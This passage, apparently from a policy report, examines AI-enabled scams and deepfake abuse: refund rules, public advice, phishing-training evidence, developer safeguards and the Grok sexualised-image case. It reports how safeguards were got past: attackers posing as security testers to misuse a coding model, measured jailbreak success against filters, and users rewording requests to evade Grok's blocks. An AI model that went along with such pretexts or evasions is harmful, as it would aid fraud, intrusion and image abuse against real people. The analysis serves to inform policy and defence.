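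The regulator's main evidence against this is that firms refused only 3% of claims for lack of caution over 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. This is weak evidence, because a refusal requires gross negligence, and one bank said the threshold was so high that it had never refused a claim on this ground. Another firm refused 28% of claims by value. When firms did refuse claims, they most often cited the customer's failure to answer their questions after the scam, which is unrelated to how careful the customer was when paying. There are also no figures from before the rule for comparison.

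Repeat claims are somewhat better evidence, because their share should grow if refunds make people careless. That share rose after the rule took effect, but no faster than before. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, and people who don't know about refunds can't take more risks because of them. About half of recent victims had not even tried to get their money back. This protection against moral hazard will weaken as more people learn about the rule. Of people who had already received a refund, 53% were confident of getting one again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

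The rise in purchase scams fits the prediction about trainers, but growth in online shopping could also explain it, as could offenders shifting to payments too small to trigger an alert. The £100 excess was meant to keep customers careful in just these cases, and it is a noticeable share of the average purchase scam, which cost roughly £690 in early 2026, based on Business Quarter's figures. Since some firms deduct the excess and others do not, the regulator could check whether purchase scams have grown faster at the firms that refund everything.

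Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded that the customer was lying. In a survey of 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the whole increase came from medium and large firms that had not joined the code. False claims are hard to detect within five days, so the true number is probably higher.

Moral hazard is a poor reason to deny the father a refund. He paid because he thought a kidnapper was holding his daughter, and he is unlikely to have been thinking about a refund. The argument is stronger when people lose money on bargains offered by strangers, and legislators could set a higher excess for those claims without reducing his refund.

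### The firms that pay nothing

Banks complain that they pay for scams that begin on other companies' services. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and 16% on telephone networks, but each accounted for a third of the losses because telephone scams cost more per victim. UK Finance objects to an ["asymmetry of liability"] in which banks are the only sector that has to reimburse customers, while others profit from fraud on their platforms. It wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to put stricter duties on platforms that carry high-risk advertising, and it wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment. It has also proposed that technology and telephone companies help pay for prevention.

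The association represents the companies that now repay victims, and its figures show where offender and victim made contact, but not what the platform or network could have stopped or at what cost. A marketplace that hosts a hundred adverts from one fake seller can see a pattern that each buyer's bank cannot. But a telephone company may know less than the victim's bank, as in the father's case. Under the British rule, a bank that refunds a customer can recover money only from the receiving firm, so the rule gives platforms and telephone companies no financial reason to improve.

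The same is true of companies that supply AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that UK Finance blamed the rise in scams in 2025 partly on AI, which has lowered the "barrier for entry" for criminals and helps them imitate celebrities and relatives. Neither UK Finance's figures nor the evaluation measures how many scams used AI. In the invented kidnapping, the two banks would share the refund and the voice service would owe nothing, even though it had the script.

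### How other countries share the loss

Singapore, Australia and the European Union have each brought in companies other than banks, in different ways.

| Scheme | Who pays the victim | Would it cover the father? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's reimbursement rule | Sending and receiving firms, with no need to prove fault | Yes, if the money went to a British account at another firm |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | The bank if it broke a listed duty; otherwise the telephone company if it broke one of its own; otherwise nobody | No, because he made the payment himself |
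| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | A bank, telephone company or platform that failed in its duties | Only if he could show such a failure |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | The bank, chiefly when the offender posed as that bank | Probably not, unless his bank had neglected required fraud controls |

Singapore's framework took effect in December 2024. It covers phishing, in which an offender uses a fake website to collect a victim's login details and then empties the account. Banks must, among other duties, send alerts and delay risky actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new security token. Telephone companies must filter text messages. A bank that failed in any of its duties bears the whole loss, even if the telephone company also failed. Claims are quick to decide because an adjudicator only has to work down a list. But victims get nothing under the framework if their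 bank and telephone company both met their duties, and it does not cover social platforms. Singapore's police recorded lower scam losses in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but the framework can't explain much of the drop because most of the losses came from payments that victims made themselves, which it excludes.

Australia's parliament passed its framework in February 2025. It requires companies in sectors the government designates, starting with banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms, to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. This comes closest to making every company in the chain responsible for dealing with scams. Victims can claim compensation only from a company that broke its duties, and several companies may each blame the others. In late 2025 the government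 was still consulting on the sectors and their detailed codes, so the main duties had not begun. Reported scam losses in Australia had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, before the law existed, so anyone evaluating it will have the same difficulty Frontier Economics had in separating a policy's effect from earlier trends.

EU negotiators provisionally agreed on their regulation in November 2025. A bank will have to refund a customer who paid an offender posing as the bank, if she reports the fraud to the police and the bank. The bank can then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This gives platforms a reason to act on reports of scams without the victim having to sue them. The regulation has no results yet because it gives firms a long period to prepare after its adoption. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands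 tougher action on scams* reports that APP scams grew from 35% of the value of Irish payment fraud in 2024 to more than 45% in the central bank's latest review, with losses of €74.8 million.

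## Can advice to the public prevent AI-enabled fraud and abuse?

Outside Britain, the father would probably have to bear the loss himself, so it matters whether advice could have stopped him from paying. Police forces, consumer agencies, charities and banks all publish advice on guarding against cloned voices and deepfakes. Some of it would protect him even from a perfect imitation of his daughter, but the rest works only while imitations have flaws.

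### What officials and firms advise

Much of the current advice on cloned voices is to check the caller's identity by some means other than the voice. Stop! Think Fraud's *How to spot phone fraud*, a page from a British government campaign, tells people to "Agree a safe phrase with your close friends and family" and to hang up on any supposed relative who can't give it. Age UK's *AI scams* adds that families should never share the phrase by text or online, where an offender could find it. In June 2026 a detective at the City of London Police gave similar advice about callers who claim to be from the police or a bank: "Hang up and call us back on a phone number" from the official website. Offenders can fake the number shown on the phone's screen, so it doesn't confirm who is calling.

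The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* also suggests asking the caller something that only the real person would know, or calling another relative even if the caller has demanded secrecy.

Other advice asks people to spot fakes themselves. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) tells them to look for distorted hands, unrealistic teeth and inaccurate shadows, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. According to Which?'s *Deepfake phone calls*, people can usually spot celebrity deepfakes that promote investments, because the audio often sounds robotic. Police Scotland's *Voice cloning scams* also recommends keeping accounts private and not sharing audio or video publicly, so that offenders have less to copy.

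| Advice | What it depends on | Does it work against a perfect fake? |
|---|---|---|
| Look or listen for flaws | Noticing a flaw that is there | No |
| Ask for a code word | Agreeing on one beforehand and remembering to ask | Yes |
| Hang up and call a known number | Having the number, and somebody answering | Yes |
| Ask a private question | The answer not being online | Yes, if the offender can't look it up |
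| Post less audio and video | Offenders finding no clip anywhere | It may prevent the fake, but it doesn't help once one exists |
| Never send money to someone met only online | Keeping to the rule | Yes |

Leaflets often combine advice on spotting fakes with advice on verifying identity. *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), which the American Bankers Association Foundation produced with the FBI, recommends examining shadows and lighting as well as agreeing on code words.

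Asking a caller a private question is a weaker identity check than it seems. The FTC suggests "What kind of dog do you have?", but it also warns that scammers may have studied the family's social media, where people post pictures of their dogs. A code word avoids this problem, although a scammer posing as a kidnapper can take the phone away from the supposed daughter before anyone asks her for the word.

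Calling back needs no preparation. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes how callers demanded a ransom from Jennifer DeStefano, an American mother, for her 15-year-old daughter. The cloned voice thoroughly deceived her, and the scam failed only when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip.

### Herley's calculation

People ignore most security advice. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that they were being rational, not lazy as experts have often claimed. He pointed out that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it, but only those who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

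Let *p* be the share of people who fall for an attack each year, *H* the harm to each victim, and Δ*p* how much the advice reduces *p*. The advice is worth following only if its burden on the average person is less than Δ*p* × *H*. Even advice that stopped every attack would be worth no more than *p* × *H*.

Herley's main example was advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of American internet users a year and that each victim spent ten hours (600 minutes) dealing with the consequences. The average user therefore lost 0.0037 × 600 = 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

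He valued time at $14.50 an hour, twice the federal minimum wage, and counted 180 million American adults online. The minute a day cost $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' time. Including stolen money hardly changed the comparison, because he put phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks appeared to absorb almost all of them.

The calculation depends heavily on the figure of a minute a day, which Herley assumed rather than measured. A practised user might need less time, checking the address only when a message looked odd. Herley also left out victims' distress, and the victims of the crime he wrote about usually got their money back, whereas the father would not.

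AI fraud increases potential losses, but not enough to justify constant vigilance. According to Moneywise, the FBI's first annual fraud report to include a section on AI counted roughly $893 million in losses reported by victims of AI-related scams. At Herley's rates, spending a minute a day examining voices and videos would cost nearly 18 times as much. Many victims never report, so the true losses are higher. But even if AI scams accounted for 12% of the $68 billion in Gallup's estimate, their share of the scams respondents reported, the total would be about $8 billion, or half the cost of the minute a day.

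A code word does much better because a family agrees on it once. If the conversation takes ten minutes of each person's time and everyone remembers the word for five years, it would cost $87 million a year for all 180 million adults to do this. Code words would then pay for themselves if they prevented about a tenth of the losses reported to the FBI. They may not prevent even that much, since many of those losses probably came from scams in which nobody imitated a relative.

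### Hundreds of tips, badly ranked

The father would also have to notice the advice about code words among everything else that experts tell him to do. For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) asked 50 people to write search queries about digital security, collected the top 20 Google results for each query, and added pages that security specialists and librarians recommended. These pages contained 374 different pieces of advice for ordinary users.

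The researchers then asked 1,586 Americans how easy the advice would be to understand and follow, and 41 security professionals whether it would work. Most of it did fairly well when judged one piece at a time, and the professionals considered 89% of it effective. But they also put 118 pieces among the top five things a user should do, and ordinary users put 146 among their top three. The two groups' priorities had little or no correlation.

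The figure of 118 probably overstates the professionals' disagreement. Three professionals rated each piece of advice, so on average each saw fewer than 30 of the 374 pieces and could not compare them all. Their ratings were also opinions about what works, and some of these were out of date. For example, some professionals thought it harmful not to change passwords regularly, although the American standards agency NIST had stopped recommending regular changes. Even so, someone with time for only five precautions could not have learned from the professionals which five to take.

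Advice on AI scams has the same problem. A July 2026 FBI alert about scammers posing as bureau staff gives 17 tips without ranking them and makes the same point about social media twice. One of these scams exploits the standard advice to report fraud by using an AI-generated video of a senior FBI official to send victims to a fake copy of the bureau's complaints website.

### What happened when a hospital trained its staff

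Unlike a public campaign, an employer can advise people at the moment they make a mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of this approach at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. The emails used ten stories, such as a change to the vacation policy, and employees failed if they clicked on the link.

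The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, those who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a lesson about phishing, either a static page or an interactive exercise. Within each format, one group got general tips and the other was shown the clues they had missed in the email they had just fallen for.

Employees in the four training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The topic of the message mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had failed at least once. Those who had recently taken the hospital's required annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

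Few employees read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. The trial therefore shows how well such programmes work in an ordinary workplace, but not how much someone could learn by studying a lesson properly.

People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid bad links. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because finishing a static lesson had no such benefit.

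Other studies found that training helped more. Ho and colleagues review laboratory experiments with mostly positive results, but the participants were volunteers, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the training. A study of 19,000 employees by Siadati and colleagues also found that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails, though it had no randomised control group. But Lain and colleagues did have one in their 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees, and the trained employees failed more often than the untrained ones. The San Diego study also found one large effect that doesn't show in its average. A fake warning about a login account fooled 3.4% of the control group but about 1.1% of the trained employees.

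Herley had praised lessons shown only to people who fall for a fake message, because they take no time from anyone else. In San Diego, however, most employees eventually fell for at least one, although a typical email fooled only about a tenth of them.

Employers have reasons to continue the training even if it achieves little, since regulators and insurers may expect it. In *Moving from a “Human-as-Problem” to a “Human-as-Solution” Cybersecurity Mindset*, Zimmermann and Renaud found that governments and security companies generally treat people as the problem. They add that organisations often respond to a breach by retraining everyone.

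### Can people hear a cloned voice?

Advice to listen closely assumes that people can tell synthetic audio from authentic audio. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) tested this online in December 2025 with 47 native English speakers from the United States. Each participant listened to 20 clips and marked any parts that sounded artificial. Five clips were authentic, five were entirely synthetic, and ten were authentic recordings with synthetic segments spliced in.

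Participants marked 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips as synthetic, and 29.3% of the synthetic speech in the spliced clips. They wrongly marked only 3.6% of the speech in the authentic clips, but listeners who mark very little will make few errors of this kind.

The 91.7% doesn't mean that the clips fooled 92 listeners out of 100, because someone who marked only one odd word in a long clip would count as missing nearly everything else. When the researchers pooled the marks, the group classed all five synthetic clips as partly synthetic, so at least some people heard something wrong. Participants also rated the synthetic voices lower for quality. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that a listener may feel that something is off without acting on it, and a father with that feeling might still pay.

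He might do better than these participants because he knows his daughter's voice, while they were listening to strangers. But he might do worse because they knew that some clips might be fake and could replay each one as often as they liked. The sample was also small, and the study tested only audio.

The San Diego trial suggests that a believable story matters most in written messages. A language model can help an offender write one that suits the target's employer. The FBI pointed out in 2024 that these models can also remove the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give foreign scammers away.

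### Why advice about flaws goes out of date

Herley described how advice about web addresses kept failing. Early phishing sites often had addresses made up of numbers, so advisers told people to distrust those. Phishers switched to misspelled names, such as "paypal" with the numeral 1 in place of the last letter, and advisers told people to check the spelling. Phishers then put the correctly spelled name in the wrong part of a longer address, so users had to learn how web addresses work.

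AI developers do much of the work of making fakes convincing for offenders. A company that sells synthetic voices to audiobook publishers wants to remove robotic rhythm and strange pauses, and removing them also makes the voices more convincing to scammers' targets. Erscoi and Kinnunen cite research showing that listeners still rely on these cues, although modern systems no longer reliably produce them. An offender can also make several versions of a clip and use the most convincing one.

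Official advice has changed more slowly. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) still told people to look for distorted hands and listen to a caller's tone, though it now added that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify" and that a cloned voice can sound "nearly identical" to the real one. The bureau repeated all of this in July 2026. Herley compares withdrawing advice to declassifying documents, because in both cases the official who decides takes a risk and gains nothing.

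Outdated advice can also mislead people. Someone who checks a video for distorted hands and finds normal ones may conclude that it is real. The FBI lists lag as a warning sign, but a poor connection can also cause lag in a genuine call.

Code words and callbacks don't become less reliable as AI-generated voices improve. Offenders will look for ways around them, perhaps by tricking a relative into revealing the word, but they have to do that family by family, whereas a better voice model helps them against everyone at once.

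### When the target has nothing to check

None of this advice helps someone whose photograph an offender turns into sexual material. In its 2024 alert, the FBI warned that criminals use AI to make pornographic images of a person and demand payment. The target already knows the image is fake, so she has nothing to verify. Other people's ability to recognise a fake doesn't protect her much either, because a classmate can know the image is fake and still share it.

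The only preventive advice relevant to her case is to post fewer pictures, make her accounts private and accept only followers she knows. This may stop a stranger, but in a case like Westfield's the offender could well be one of those followers. To be safe from fellow pupils, a girl would have to stay out of team photographs and yearbooks and keep anyone from photographing her.

Advice can still help a victim report the image and ask a platform to remove it, though by then others may have copied it. Schools might prevent more harm by addressing potential offenders, since a 15-year-old may not have thought about how such an image harms the person in it. A professional extortionist already knows, so stopping him depends on the people who run the image generator or the platform where he finds his targets.

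### When advice is worth the trouble

Advice is most likely to be worth following when people rarely have to act on it and it works however good the fake is. One example is calling back before sending money to a relative who seems to be in trouble. Suppose the call takes three minutes, which is worth 73 cents at Herley's rate. The call is then worth making if more than one in about 14,000 such requests would otherwise lead to a $10,000 loss. Similar reasoning applies to ringing the bank on the number printed on the card before moving money to a "safe" account.

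Herley also recommends aiming advice at the people most at risk. Navy Federal, an American credit union, tells customers to ask for the code word if someone claims to be a grandson in trouble. A bank can target this warning more narrowly by giving it only to customers who are about to make an unusual payment, so that it takes up no one else's time.

It is hard to get a frightened person to follow the advice. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, quoted by Scientific American, DeStefano asked how often anyone had stopped a loved one in despair to check their identity, and answered "more than likely, never". Neither the FBI nor Stop! Think Fraud cites a trial showing how many people remember to ask for a code word during such a call.

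The evidence that people call back is slightly better. In June 2026 the City of London Police received more than 260 calls within hours from people suspicious of a call from a faked number. But anyone who believed the caller would have had no reason to ring the police.

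## What can developers and deployers prevent, and at what cost?

A company that runs an AI model receives the offender's request before any generated voice or picture reaches a target. The misuse it can stop depends on what it can learn from that request and the customer's account. The usual safeguards work at different points, and all of them burden honest customers in some way.

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | What it examines | Main cost |
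|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Developer | Text, pictures or sound, before training | Abilities that honest users wanted |
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | The conversation so far | Refused legitimate requests |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Developer or deployer | What goes into the model and what comes out | Computing, and more mistaken refusals |
| Monitoring and bans | Whoever runs the service or holds the account | Patterns across many requests | Privacy and staff time |
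| Identity checks and restricted access | Whoever holds the account | Documents and credentials | Privacy, delay and people shut out |
| Reports to police | Whoever finds the misuse | The results of monitoring | Privacy and false suspicion |

### Training, refusals and filters

Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large collection of images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The organisation behind the collection then withdrew it. Miotti and Wasil (2024) point out in *Combatting deepfakes* that the withdrawal was voluntary, and want the law to require developers to keep illegal material out of their training data. Honest users lose nothing when a developer removes such pictures. Removing all nudity would make a model less useful to artists and medical illustrators, and the model may still combine innocent things it has learned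 into an abusive picture.

Miotti and Wasil, who work for the campaign group Control AI, also want developers to make models refuse harmful requests. They compare this to satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. But a chip can measure its speed, while a model has to infer a user's purpose from the request, and a security researcher and a thief may ask about the same software flaw.

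A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Deployers can add one to a model that another company trained. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the developer Anthropic tested filters meant to stop its model, Claude, from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 generated attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

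Hardly anyone is trying to build a weapon, so even 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals would affect far more other conversations than real attempts. If ten conversations in a million were real attempts, the filters would stop nine or ten of them and refuse about 3,800 other conversations, or roughly 400 for each attempt stopped. That many refusals may be justified to prevent a chemical attack, but they wouldn't be to prevent rude messages, so a developer can't simply apply its strictest filter to every kind of misuse.

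Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the older one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one's. A delay of hours won't stop a determined expert, but it might well stop someone who wants to fake a kidnapping that same day. Those results concern weapons, on which developers have concentrated their efforts, and are weak evidence of how well a model resists requests for scam scripts.

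### What monitoring finds, and when

A request that looks harmless by itself may no longer look harmless when read with the 500 before it. A company that hosts a model can keep records of requests, limit how quickly a customer sends them, and close the customer's account.

Developers' misuse reports suggest that they often detect misuse after the harm has begun. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating it, closing accounts and warning the targets. In August it had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded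 ransoms. Monitoring cut both campaigns short, which gave some protection to organisations that the attackers had not yet reached.

A company's misuse reports can't show what share of misuse it catches, because they cover only the offenders it has found. The company also chooses which of those cases to publish.

Developers and deployers see different evidence of misuse. A firm that sells synthetic voices to audiobook publishers knows its customers' names, contracts and usual orders, while the developer that supplies its model may see only text from one business account. But if an offender uses five such firms with the same supplier, that supplier may be the only company that could link the activity. Neither can detect what the other can unless they share information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

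Banning offenders does little if they can open another account in a minute. Miotti and Wasil therefore want providers of models and computing power to adopt something like the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. This would deter people who fear being traced. It would also exclude people without identity papers and discourage a woman with a violent husband from asking for advice under her own name. The company would also hold its customers' identity documents, and an impostor with stolen documents might still pass the check.

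These costs are easier to justify for a few dangerous abilities than for all uses. A developer can give most customers a model that refuses to answer advanced questions about viruses, and let laboratories apply for a less restricted one. The developer can then use a laboratory's credentials to judge its purpose, which its questions alone would not reveal. Even so, the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10%, even if governments and companies adopted practical precautions. This is a collective opinion, which the researchers warn against reading as a measured frequency.

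A company that finds an apparent plan for violence can also tell the police. OpenAI had to decide whether to do so over an account it had banned months before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A company that waits for an explicit and imminent threat will miss people who are vague about their plans, but reporting everything alarming will send police to harmless users, such as crime novelists, and may lead people with violent thoughts to stop telling anyone about them.

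### Asking the speaker

The voice service in the invented kidnapping could have required the speaker's consent without having to guess the caller's purpose. In its 2025 test, Consumer Reports found that four services, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, relied on a ticked box.

Claburn reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also required only a name and an email address to open an account, so they knew little about who their customers were. Descript's identity check was therefore among the weakest of the six companies', although its consent check was the strongest. If someone got past the consent check, Descript might have had trouble identifying that person to the police.

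Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample, relied partly on what companies said about themselves, and didn't get answers from all of them. Those weaknesses hardly affect the main result, because the testers made the clones themselves. However, six companies can't represent the whole market. Repeating the test would show whether bad publicity was enough to change their practices.

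Consumer Reports recommended that services require a recorded consent statement unique to each job and watermark the audio they generate, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Software can detect a watermark but listeners usually can't, so it would have helped the father only if his telephone or the telephone company had checked for it during the call. The consent statement would have stopped the job earlier, and would take an honest customer perhaps a minute to record. This requirement would be harder to meet for someone who has lost her voice to illness and wants to rebuild it from old recordings, so a service would need another way to serve her.

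### Grok and the pictures of real people

A much larger case began in December 2025, when people used the chatbot Grok to undress others in photographs. xAI develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. deploys it on the social platform X. xAI is also a deployer, because it offers Grok on its own website and operates the @Grok account on X. Users can address that account in a public thread, and it posts its pictures there.

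The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It draws heavily on what the two companies told investigators.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About April 2025 | The @Grok account begins editing pictures at users' request |
| July 2025 | xAI introduces a model that keeps a person's face closer to the original photograph |
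| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's |
| 28 December | The companies start investigating; the @Grok account apologises for a sexualised picture of two young girls |
| 3 January 2026 | X says that users who prompt Grok for illegal content will face consequences |
| 8 January | xAI blocks requests for sexualised pictures of real people through the @Grok account, and limits the account's image generation to paying subscribers |
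| 14 January | xAI extends the block to Grok on X and to its own site, by its account |

Estimates of the volume differ, partly because they count different things. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts it reviewed, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children and estimated just over three million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group used AI to help class 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. The group estimated that more than 23,000 showed children.

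"Sexualised" is broader than "illegal", and some adults may have asked for pictures of themselves. The Canadian office took no position on the exact number, but it noted that the companies didn't deny that there were abusive images. They could not supply a better count. By 6 March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on its own site.

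### "The same consequences"

Elon Musk, who controls both companies, first blamed users, according to Lawfare. X then announced that people who asked Grok for illegal material would "suffer the same consequences" as those who uploaded it. The announcement followed a 2 January order from the Indian government to remove unlawful material, ThePrint reports. A legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) described the response as blaming the users, and could not tell what action X had taken against any of them.

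X Corp. later told the Canadian investigators that it had suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police. The companies also argued that they did not need the consent of the people in the pictures because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". A user who asks an AI tool to undress a classmate deserves blame, but X's threat did not stop such requests. X made the threat on 3 January, and the estimates of millions of images cover the days up to 8 January.

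The technical restrictions did more. The research group AI Forensics examined over 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in minimal clothing in more than half. By 13–14 January the share had fallen to nearly 10%. Some users may have lost interest, and limiting access to paying subscribers must have changed who was requesting images. Still, a drop of that size within two weeks is hard to explain without the restrictions.

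The measures had gaps, since X publicly promised to block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such pictures are illegal. Matthews (2026) writes that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok site, where a researcher at AI Forensics could still generate realistic nudity. That finding is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement to Canada that it had applied the same measures to the site on 14 January, unless the measures were in place and didn't work.

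In March X Corp. said that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Canadian office replied that nobody knew the original total. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

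### Who had control?

Users had the wrongful purpose, but the companies decided whether they could act on it within seconds, using a stranger's photograph, and where the stranger's friends could see the result. A woman in one of those photographs could control only whether she posted it herself, and sometimes someone else had posted it.

The Canadian office found that the trouble occurred mainly through the @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures since the spring. The flood of pictures came within days of the new "Edit Image" button, but that button sent users to Grok's own site. Publicity may have mattered as much as the new feature, because each picture in a public thread showed other users what the tool would do and how to ask for it.

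xAI had overlooked this. Its privacy assessment covered Grok generally and treated the @Grok account as just another way to reach the same service. It did foresee that offenders might make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It relied partly on limiting people who had not logged in, so that misuse would lead back to an account that xAI could ban. This is a sensible plan against a few bad actors. It fails when thousands of people do the same thing at once, a risk that xAI did not consider. The assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

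X Corp. was no more alert to the risks. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the platform's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users.

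The companies told the Canadian office that "adversarial users" had deliberately worded requests to get past existing safeguards. This defence has some force, because no filter catches every phrasing. The office also accepted that checking the consent of everyone in a picture may be impractical on a general-purpose platform, where one photograph can show several people. But a company that can't check consent can refuse to make any revealing images of real people. This would frustrate some legitimate users, such as a swimwear shop or a man who wants a joke picture of himself in a bikini, but it would protect everyone else whose face is online. The office thought that xAI could have built strong safeguards before launch at comparable cost, though it gave no figures.

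It concluded that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law, because they developed, hosted and offered the tool for profit. It also criticised them for taking over ten days after 28 December to introduce the main technical restrictions. It recommended that they suspend the image generator until they could prove their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said he lacked the powers to enforce the law effectively.

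A Dutch judge ordered xAI to stop Grok from making nude images of people without their consent. The company faces fines of €100,000 for each day it disobeys, up to €10 million, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*. Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide in January. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards.

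The larger regulators have been slower. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. In February it said that it could examine how X handled the images but could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate site (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still contained no provisional decision. The European Commission began investigating on 26 January and had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

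### Models that nobody can switch off

xAI could restrict Grok within days because the model ran on computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, has no such option. Miotti and Wasil contrast OpenAI's DALL-E, an image generator whose maker could monitor requests and withdraw access, with DeepFaceLab, whose users download the software. Its makers cannot see what people do with it, ban anyone, or repair a copy that is already on somebody's computer. A person with some skill can also retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses.

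The developer of an open-weight model can still clean the training data and test the model before release. Websites can decline to host versions that someone has adapted for sexual deepfakes, and companies that rent out computing power can watch for abuse, although an offender with a good home computer doesn't need to rent any. Releasing the weights means losing some control, but it lets outside researchers study the model closely and lets a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company.

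Open tools also weaken the case for safeguards on hosted ones, since an offender refused by one company may use an open tool instead. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged this to Claburn but still thought it worth pressing companies to do better. She is probably right about voice cloning. Finding, installing and running a program takes more effort than filling in a web form, and some people who would falsely tick a box on the form won't make that effort.

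### How much harm does a model add?

The marginal risk of a model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a web search gives the same answer, refusing to give it protects nobody and annoys honest users. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst should specify the threat and establish how much harm occurs without the model and how well existing defences work, then assess what the model adds and how easily defences could adapt. The analyst should also state any assumptions. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps.

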